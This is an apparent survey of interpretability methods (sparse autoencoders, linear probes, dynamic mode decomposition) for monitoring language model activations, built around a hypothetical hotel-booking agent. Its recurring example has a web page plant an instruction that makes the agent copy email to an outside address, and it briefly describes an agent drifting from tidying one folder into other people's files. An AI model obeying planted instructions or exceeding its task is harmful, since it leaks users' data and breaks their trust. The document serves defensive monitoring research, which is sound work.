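# Static feature dictionaries and temporal mode decompositions for understanding what language models compute

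## Activations and the orders in which they change

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, producing millions of intermediate numbers in the process. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to explain, predict or control what the model does. Static feature dictionaries and temporal mode decompositions are two ways of breaking the numbers into parts that people can name. A static feature dictionary lists the concepts present in one snapshot of the numbers at a time. A temporal mode decomposition takes a series of snapshots in order and describes how the numbers change from one to the next.

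The difference matters most for behaviour that takes many steps. Developers now run language models as agents that search the web, edit files and send messages. A harmful act late in a run may be caused by something thousands of words earlier, but most methods for tracing a model's internal circuits explain the choice of a single token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens as still hard to explain.

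### The activation grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The results form a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer. The vector in each cell is called the activation, or hidden state, at that position and layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. For a text of 500 tokens, the grid in this model has 16,000 cells and holds about 65 million numbers.

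A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. The picture of it as a shared channel, which every component reads from and writes to, comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Then

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t},$$

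where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range.) Adding up from the bottom, any activation equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have written at that position so far.

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a score, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the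 example of the word "bank". Its initial vector is the same in every text, and the activation comes to represent a riverbank only after attention adds information from "water", "mud" and "fish".

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so an activation never changes when later text arrives, which is convenient for monitoring a model while it runs. Only the last position has access to the whole input, so the search for a hidden trigger in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concentrates on that position. A less obvious restriction, which Beckmann and Queloz mention in a footnote, is that attention works layer by layer. A head in layer 3 reads layer 2's output at other positions and has no access to anything that higher layers computed there.

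To generate text, the model converts the final activation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and computes a new column of the grid. The sampled token is the only thing that passes from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it carries at most 17 bits. All other information from earlier columns reaches the new one sideways, through attention.

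### Three axes

Researchers follow activations along three axes. The layer axis runs through the model's layers at one token position within one pass. The token axis runs through the text, usually at one fixed layer. The step axis runs through larger units: sentences of reasoning, an agent's actions, or turns in a conversation. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a path along layers vertical and a path along tokens horizontal. Neighbouring states are connected differently on each axis, and much of the later argument over methods is about this difference.

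Along the layer axis, each state is directly connected to the previous one, since $h_{\ell,t}$ contains $h_{\ell-1,t}$ as a term in the sum. But every layer has its own weights, so the rule for updating the state changes from layer to layer. This makes a physical system with fixed laws a poor analogy. Neighbouring states are also very similar. Fernando and Guitchounts took two readings per layer at the last token of 1,000 text samples and correlated each coordinate with its own value at the next reading. The correlations began above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Some of this similarity follows from the additive design. Any method for predicting the next layer's state has to beat the identity baseline, which assumes that nothing changes.

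The token axis offers far longer sequences, and at a fixed layer the same weights apply at every position. But successive activations along this axis are connected only indirectly. The activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ can first affect position $t+1$ at layer $\ell+1$, as one of many inputs available to the attention heads, so it has no effect on the activation at position $t+1$ and layer $\ell$. Because the model computes each state from all the text so far, a rule that predicts a state from the previous one alone is a contested approximation.

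The activations of neighbouring tokens nonetheless have a great deal in common. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) approximated each activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the sum explained up to 80 percent of the activation's variance. A little of this would be expected by chance, since 500 arbitrary vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 12 percent of a random vector's variance, but most of it must reflect shared context.

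On the step axis, the researcher decides what counts as one state. A step may be 20 or 2,000 tokens long, and they have to reduce it to a single vector, for instance by averaging its activations or keeping the last. Some of what happens between steps is outside the model, such as when an agent calls a tool and a web server returns text that the model did not write. The sequences are also short. A run of 40 actions gives only 40 states, but a linear map between vectors of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries to estimate. The layer axis has the same problem with its 32 states. Researchers work around this by compressing the states first or by pooling many runs.

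### Concepts as directions

A single coordinate of an activation seldom means anything on its own. Most interpretability work assumes instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

in which $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength in this particular cell. To estimate the strength, one projects the activation onto the direction. A direction together with its strength is a feature.

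The best-known example comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that some concepts work as directions, since changing the feature's strength changed the model's behaviour. But Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis that concepts are directions as a useful approximation.

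An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more concepts than that if their directions only have to be almost perpendicular. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. Superposition is much more useful in large spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

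Superposition causes interference between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. Superposition therefore works as long as features seldom occur together.

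In another of their examples, two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and each is active 5 percent of the time. A decoder with a cut-off recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Probes, small classifiers that predict a labelled property from an activation, are usually linear, so a poor probe score is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

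It is still unclear how much large language models rely on superposition. Researchers inferred superposition from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without it.

### Static and temporal methods

A static method takes a single activation as input. A probe returns one score for it, while a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, returns a short list of active features and their strengths. Changing the order of the activations therefore doesn't change the description each one receives.

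A temporal method takes a whole sequence of activations in order and describes how they change. Dynamic mode decomposition, for example, fits one linear map from each state to the next and splits it into modes, which are patterns that grow, fade or oscillate at a fixed rate. *DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) applies it along the token axis. Other temporal models label the regime the system is in at each moment. Shuffling the activations should change the result. If it doesn't, the method has found nothing about time, so a shuffled-order control is one of the more informative checks in this literature.

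A static method analyses each activation without using the neighbouring ones, but it can still find information from earlier tokens. The activation at token 900, for example, contains whatever attention has fetched from token 100. Several recent designs combine elements of both approaches by building time into a feature dictionary. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, separates features that should stay steady across a passage from features tied to single tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes such dictionaries from ordinary ones.

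For example, suppose someone asks an agent to compare three hotels and email a summary to a colleague. The agent opens the first hotel's page, which contains a prompt injection, a sentence planted by an attacker that tells AI assistants to copy all outgoing mail to an outside address. The agent then reads the other two pages, which contain several thousand tokens about rooms and prices, and calls its email tool with two recipients, the colleague and the outside address.

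With a static method, a researcher would ask what each activation contains. For example, they would check whether there is a feature for "instruction addressed to the assistant" at a given token of the hotel page, or one for "sending data to a stranger" at the tool call. Connecting these answers is a separate step. With a temporal method, the researcher would ask how activations change over the course of the run. On the token axis, they would ask how long a trace of the planted sentence lasts after the text moves on to room prices. On the step axis, they would ask whether the run took a different path after the first page than runs over clean pages take. On the layer axis, they would ask at what depth the second recipient emerges within the tool call.

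### What a monitor has to do

A monitor for behaviour of this kind has four jobs, and a method can be good at one and useless at another.

1. **Notice an event.** The planted sentence is perhaps thirty tokens long. The monitor's score has to rise there and stay low on ordinary hotel pages.
2. **Remember it.** The email call comes thousands of tokens later, and the monitor still needs the earlier signal when it judges the call. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, test exactly this, and report that slowly fading features keep an injection detectable over long contexts.
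3. **Detect slow drift.** Sometimes there is no event. An agent with orders to tidy one folder moves on to the next, then to the settings, then to other people's files, and each step looks much like the one before.
4. **Warn before an act.** An alarm after the email has gone is a record of the damage. The useful quantity is how far ahead of the act the score crosses its threshold.

Static scores can be used directly for the first job. The others require a rule for combining scores over time, and the obvious rules have drawbacks. Keeping the highest score so far also preserves false positives, and a detector that wrongly fires on one token in a thousand will do so about ten times in a clean transcript of 10,000 tokens. Temporal methods already combine information over time, but they need several states before they can estimate anything, which is awkward when the event is only thirty tokens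 long.

Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases flagged against the share of negative cases flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three transcripts that contain an injection, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four clean ones. The injected transcript scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of an injected and a clean transcript, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

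AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the positive cases are. For the same reasons, it can make a monitor look better than it would be in practice. Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains an injection, and a detector catches 90 percent of injections but also flags 5 percent of clean transcripts. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it catches 90 of the 100 injections and flags 4,995 clean transcripts, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are real. AUROC also does not account for timing unless the researcher builds it in. If each transcript's score comes from the whole text, a detector that responds only to the email call itself can reach 1.0 even though it would never have stopped a message.

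## Sparse dictionaries and probes, and what they assume about time

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are the two main static methods. An autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, while a probe learns one direction from labelled ones. Both ignore the order of the activations they learn from, although activations from the same text are closely related. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

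### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code has more entries than the input, but nearly all of them are zero for any one activation. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with about half a million features, of which 64 are active at each token.

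The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix to get one number per feature, and a sparsity rule $S$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each weighted by its strength:

$$z = S\big(W(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat h = b+\sum_i z_i\phi_i.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the code, $\phi_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat h$ the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the offsets $b$ and $c$, and the directions to make a loss as small as possible. In the simplest design, the loss is

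$$\mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the code at a price $\lambda$. The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, halving every strength and doubling every direction would give the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

For a small example, take activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features: $\phi_1=(1,0)$ for room prices, $\phi_2=(0,1)$ for instructions addressed to the assistant, and $\phi_3=(-0.6,-0.8)$ for the Byzantine Empire. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with both offsets at zero. The activation $(2.0, 0.5)$ then gives the numbers 2.0, 0.5 and −1.6. Setting the negative one to zero leaves a code that reconstructs the activation exactly. A weaker activation, $(0.1, 0.3)$, gives 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3. The common sparsity rules treat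 this pair differently:

| Sparsity rule | Code for (2.0, 0.5) | Code for (0.1, 0.3) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | 1.8, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.13 |
| TopK, K = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.26 |
| BatchTopK, average of 1 | 2.0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | 2.0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |

The L1 codes in the table minimise the loss, but they are too small. An exact code for $(2.0, 0.5)$ has a loss of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, while the shrunken code has a loss of 0.92. TopK has no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. It keeps the $K$ largest numbers and zeroes the rest, but because $K$ is the same for every activation, it drops the instruction feature from the strong activation and still gives the weak one a feature. BatchTopK keeps the largest numbers across a whole batch of activations, so some get more features than others. JumpReLU keeps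 every number above a threshold that it learns in training. BatchTopK also switches to a threshold after training, because an activation processed alone has no batch to be ranked against.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. They report mixed results when comparing BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by how much worse the model predicts text after the reconstruction replaces the activation. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, where a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them with $K=20$ but only 23.4 percent with $K=50$.

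With real activations, there is no list of true features to check against, so researchers have to work out what each learned feature means. They usually show another language model texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones have in common. The resulting labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that detected Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, though its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

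An inactive feature is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, because a general feature stays at zero wherever a more specific one covers the case. Researchers call this absorption. For example, a feature for instructions might be inactive on an instruction about email because an email feature already accounts for it. A monitor that checked only the general feature would miss an attack that used such an instruction.

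### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned direction $\theta$, adds an offset $\beta$, and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+\beta)}}.$$

Researchers usually fit the probe by logistic regression. Each training activation has a label $y$, 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, and the loss is $-\ln p$ for the positive examples and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the negative ones. A penalty on the size of $\theta$ discourages overfitting.

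Suppose the activation $(2.0, 0.5)$ comes from a hotel page with a planted instruction and $(2.0, -0.5)$ comes from a clean page. Starting from $\theta=(0,0)$, the probe gives both a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss for each example is $(p-y)h$, so one gradient descent step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to half the difference between the two activations, $(0, 0.5)$. The probabilities become 0.56 and 0.44, and further steps move them further apart. The first weight stays at zero because the first coordinate is 2.0 in both activations and doesn't help tell them apart.

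A TopK autoencoder with $K=1$ and the dictionary above converts both activations to the same code, $(2.0, 0, 0)$, so no classifier that receives only this code can distinguish them. The autoencoder kept what matters most for reconstruction and dropped the instruction, which was a small part of the activation.

Once trained, a probe needs only one dot product per activation, so running it on every token takes little compute. The main difficulty is getting labelled examples to train it, since there may be very few for serious misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all their negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by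 about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, this advantage almost disappeared. They caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model and that a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. They found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier can score well using only the last character. Even a sound probe shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may not use.

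### Features against probes as classifiers

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on them might need less data or generalise better than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared it with logistic regression on raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

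They then selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner might. With ample, balanced training data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, although an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks. The researchers had most expected SAEs to help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong, but adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

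SAE probes often did worse than plain probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences because it stayed at zero on the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how each method combined tokens. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text beat last-token baselines on 19.6 percent, but this comparison gave the SAE probes the whole text and the baselines only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline with a small attention mechanism that learns which tokens to weight, the SAE probes' share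 of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results with GPT-4o. Probes on each feature's highest strength generally beat raw last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers, but did worse on film-review sentiment when training data was scarce. They also generalised worse than raw probes in two of four tests, which involved moving from English to other languages or from one message format to another. Some of the advantage may again come from access to more tokens, since the main comparison was with a last-token probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline clearly matters, but that nobody can attribute all the disagreement between studies to it unless the studies use the same model, data and classifier.

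Results from 2026 agree with those of Kantamneni and colleagues. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, so the gap between probes and SAEs can't come from testing for concepts that aren't features. Logistic regression detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier for images had an F1 of about 0.998 and the best combination of SAE features had 0.897, though the two methods did not have equal supervision.

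Part of the explanation is that a reconstruction has less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Information can also be present without being concentrated in one feature. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for that property.

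Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after the negative results of 2025. Peng and colleagues argue that this pessimism applies only to tasks where the concept is known in advance. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept nobody has thought of, but an SAE gives them a list of candidate concepts to search. They have used such lists to find which themes make people click on headlines and which intermediate concepts a model represents while adding two numbers.

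Features learned without labels can also help when a dataset's labels are wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote on those sentences more often than logistic regression did. A classifier that uses only one feature has few parameters, which limits how closely it can fit mistakes in the labels.

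Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, went further and used no unsafe examples. They grouped the SAE codes of safe inputs into clusters and flagged any new input whose code was far from the nearest cluster. On Llama 3 8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for a standard measure of statistical distance and 0.972 for a linear probe trained on unsafe examples. The supervised probe did better on all six models. So a probe is the natural first choice for a known kind of misbehaviour with even a few labelled examples, while SAE features are more useful for deciding what to look for or for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

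### What the training loss assumes about time

An SAE's loss for a text is a sum of separate losses for its tokens. No term compares one token with another, so shuffling the tokens would leave the total unchanged. Lubana and colleagues worked out what this implies by treating training as Bayesian inference, in which one looks for the codes that are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

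$$-\log P(z\mid h) = -\log P(h\mid z)-\log P(z)+\text{constant}.$$

The reconstruction error plays the part of the first term on the right, which measures how well the codes account for the activations. The sparsity penalty plays the part of the second, the prior, which says how plausible the codes were before anyone looked at the activations. Since the penalty $R$ is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

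$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(z_t)\Big)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

Because the prior is a product of the same function at every token, the codes are independent and identically distributed under it, so the code at one token gives no information about the code at the next. The argument covers JumpReLU, whose penalty counts the active features at each token, as well as TopK and BatchTopK, whose budgets can also be written as sums over tokens.

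The loss therefore does not favor features that persist. A feature with strength 1 on ten tokens in a row incurs the same L1 penalty as ten different features with strength 1 on one token each. In the hotel example, the loss does not reward the dictionary for representing "this page contains an instruction" as a single steady feature.

A further consequence is that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position. TopK enforces this strictly by giving every token exactly $K$ features. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, and L1 and JumpReLU don't fix the number at all. Under these three rules, constant sparsity is only a starting assumption, and the data can override it by using more features late in a text than early on.

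An independent prior does not make the learned codes independent, because each code is a function of its activation, and tokens with similar activations will often get similar codes. The prior has most influence when several codes fit an activation equally well, which is common in a dictionary with more features than dimensions. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. It can represent the activation $(0.6,0.8)$ with the third feature at strength 1, or with the other two at 0.6 and 0.8. The L1 penalty favours the single feature, which has a total strength of 1.0 against 1.4. If the other two features had been active on each of the last twenty tokens, a method with a prior that favours persistence might reasonably choose them again, but an ordinary SAE encodes each token without using the earlier ones.

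An ordinary SAE also covers only one layer, and connecting features between layers takes other tools, such as crosscoders and attribution graphs.

### How a small budget splits neighbouring states

The second theoretical result of Lubana and colleagues concerns the sparsity budget, the number $K$ of features the SAE uses per activation. Suppose the data can vary in $m$ independent directions around some activation, and $K$ is smaller than $m$. If the SAE reconstructs the data well, some activations in that neighbourhood must use different sets of features. The set of features active in a code is called its support, so they call this support switching.

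The proof is by contradiction. Imagine that every activation in the neighbourhood used the same $K$ features. The decoder only adds up weighted directions, so all the reconstructions would lie in a flat region of at most $K$ dimensions. A region of $K$ dimensions can't cover a neighbourhood of $m$ dimensions, just as a line can't cover a patch of a plane, so some activations would have poor reconstructions. This contradicts the assumption that the SAE reconstructs the data well. (The paper's main text states the result for $K=m$ as well, but the proof doesn't cover that case. Activations on a straight line need only one feature, and it never has to change.)

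For example, the activations $(1.0, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. An SAE with $K=1$ and one feature in the direction of each activation can reconstruct both perfectly, but their codes share no features, so the codes have a cosine similarity of 0. If these were the activations at successive tokens, a monitor would show one feature vanishing and another appearing, although the activation had barely changed.

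It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The theorem requires low reconstruction error but sets no threshold. The TopK autoencoders in the same paper explained 71 to 78 percent of the activation variance, depending on the kind of text. An SAE that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained can keep the same features throughout a neighbourhood by failing to reconstruct the neighbourhood's minor directions.

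Chen and colleagues claim that nearby inputs share most of their active features, which appears to be the opposite of support switching. However, they measure nearness by the distance between SAE codes, not between the original activations. Inputs with similar codes will naturally share features, so the finding doesn't settle whether inputs with similar activations do too.

### How activations change with position

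Lubana and colleagues used three measurements on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to show that activations are not independent and identically distributed over time, so assuming that they are can do harm.

The first was of intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the activations occupy. They took the activations at the same position $t$ in $M$ different texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed the matrix $G_t$ of their cosine similarities. The estimate is

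$$\hat d(t)=\frac{M^2-M}{\|G_t\|_F^2-M},$$

where $\|G_t\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This equals one divided by the average squared similarity between different texts. If the activations were spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, the average would be 0.02 and the estimate 50. On real text, the estimate rose steadily with position.

The control was a stationary surrogate, an artificial version of the data whose statistics don't depend on position. The surrogate for intrinsic dimension shuffles the activations within each text, so any position can hold an early or a late activation. Its estimated intrinsic dimension stayed nearly constant across positions, which shows that the rise in the original data comes from the order of the activations and not from the collection as a whole.

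Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts per activation, which would eventually exceed a fixed sparsity budget. But the estimate compares different texts, and it can be high even if each activation contains a single concept. Suppose that every text has exactly one active feature, out of 50 equally common ones at right angles to each other. Two texts then share a feature one time in 50, so the average squared similarity is 0.02 and the estimate is again 50, though a sparsity budget of one would be enough. Some of the rise may occur because texts differ more from one another 300 tokens in than in their first few words. The theorem about support switching depends on how the data vary around a single activation, which this estimate doesn't measure.

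The second measurement, autocorrelation, was the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens before it. The similarity at a given distance varied with position in the text, whereas it would be constant if activations were stationary. The surrogate for this measurement replaced each similarity with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, which makes it constant by design. It shows what a stationary result would look like, but not why the real one differs. One possible reason is that tokens near the start of a text have little context before them.

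In the third measurement, 500 tokens of context explained up to 80 percent of the variance. This is the most direct evidence against independence, but it is weak evidence of how well one could forecast an activation, because the calculation fits the weights to the activation itself. Lubana and colleagues also trained a module to reconstruct activations from earlier ones, using the present activation only to guide which earlier ones to use. It explained between 29 and 40 percent of the variance. Chance also accounts for more of the variance in a smaller model. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, 500 arbitrary vectors would capture about 22 percent of a random vector's variance.

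Even with these caveats, neighbouring activations are clearly not independent. There is weaker evidence that the number of concepts per activation outgrows the sparsity budget.

### What a static method can still detect

An assumption made in training doesn't by itself limit what a method can detect afterwards, because attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues depend on this, since their probes classified texts of up to 1,024 tokens from the last token's activation alone.

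Lubana and colleagues arranged nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", in a three-by-three grid and generated text by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. After enough steps, the model's predictions followed the grid, which it could only have inferred from the text. Principal component analysis, a standard static method that ignores order, showed the grid when used to reduce the activations to two dimensions, even though the grid exists only in the sequence of words. The SAE codes of the same activations showed the grid only in part, which suggests that the sparse code lost information that each activation contained.

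Lubana and colleagues also split a model's activations on a story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, and compared each with the SAE codes using a similarity score between 0 and 1. The similarity was 0.54 for the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part, depending on the type of SAE. SAEs thus retain some slow information but capture more of what is new at each token. Their remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives the slow part a separate code.

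The mismatch may also depend on the layer. Lubana and colleagues worked mostly with layers about halfway up the model. At 81 percent of the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, the part of an activation that their method could predict from context no longer dominated, and they suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers better. Tillman and Mossing got their best probe results in GPT-4o at about 75 percent of the depth. If the predictable part also stops dominating around that depth in GPT-4o, the assumption of independence may be least harmful in some of the layers most useful for monitoring, but nobody has tested this directly.

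Probes are better suited than SAEs to detecting past events, because the researcher chooses the labels and can make them refer to the past. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) notes that linear probes can find concepts defined over a sequence of chess positions. For the hotel agent, one could collect activations from when it calls the email tool and label each by whether an earlier page contained a planted instruction. The resulting probe would be static, but it would detect an event from thousands of tokens earlier.

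A static method applied to the activation at the email call would find the instruction only if the model had carried a trace of it forward to that token and layer, in a form that a linear probe can read. Otherwise, a monitor would have to use the activations at the hotel page itself and keep a record of what it found.

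## Dynamic mode decomposition, step by step

A monitor can model how activations change and compare each new activation with the one predicted from earlier ones, instead of keeping a record of what static methods found. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which uses a single linear map, is one of the simplest such models. The fluid dynamicists Schmid and Sesterhenn introduced it in 2008 for flows of air and water. A simulation of such a flow may record hundreds of thousands of velocities at every instant, although a few patterns account for most of the motion. In *Challenges in Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Wu, Brunton and Revzen (2021) describe DMD as a descendant of principal component analysis (PCA), applied across coordinates, and the Fourier transform, applied over time.

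### From snapshots to modes

DMD starts from a sequence of states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_m$, which researchers call snapshots, such as a model's activations at successive tokens. The snapshots go into two matrices, offset by one step:

$$X=[x_0\;\;x_1\;\cdots\;x_{m-1}],\qquad Y=[x_1\;\;x_2\;\cdots\;x_m].$$

Each column of $Y$ is the successor of the same column of $X$, and the aim is a square matrix $A$ with $Y\approx AX$. Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, use the least-squares solution,

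$$A=\arg\min_A\|Y-AX\|_F^2=YX^+,$$

which makes the total squared prediction error as small as possible. Here $X^+$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If the snapshots in $X$ span the whole space, $X^+=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$, as in ordinary linear regression. If several maps fit equally well, the formula picks the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum.

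For large states, DMD avoids computing $A$ and works only in the directions where the snapshots are largest. A truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these directions:

$$X\approx U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The $r$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction, and $V$ records how much of each direction every snapshot contains. Apart from subtracting the mean, this is PCA. In the new coordinates, a state has only $r$ numbers, and the map shrinks to an $r\times r$ matrix, the reduced operator:

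$$\tilde A=U^\top AU=U^\top YV\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The next step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and eigenvectors $w_j$ of this small matrix, which satisfy $\tilde Aw_j=\lambda_jw_j$. Each nonzero eigenvalue has a mode in the original space,

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{\lambda_j}YV\Sigma^{-1}w_j.$$

Applying the fitted map to this mode just multiplies it by $\lambda_j$. An older formula, $Uw_j$, gives slightly different modes, but *Backpropagation and gradient descent for an optimized dynamic mode decomposition* (2023) reports very little difference in practice.

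Finally, one writes the first snapshot as a weighted sum of modes. The weights $b_j$ are the amplitudes, and the model for every later snapshot follows from them:

$$x_k\approx\sum_{j=1}^{r}b_j\lambda_j^k\phi_j.$$

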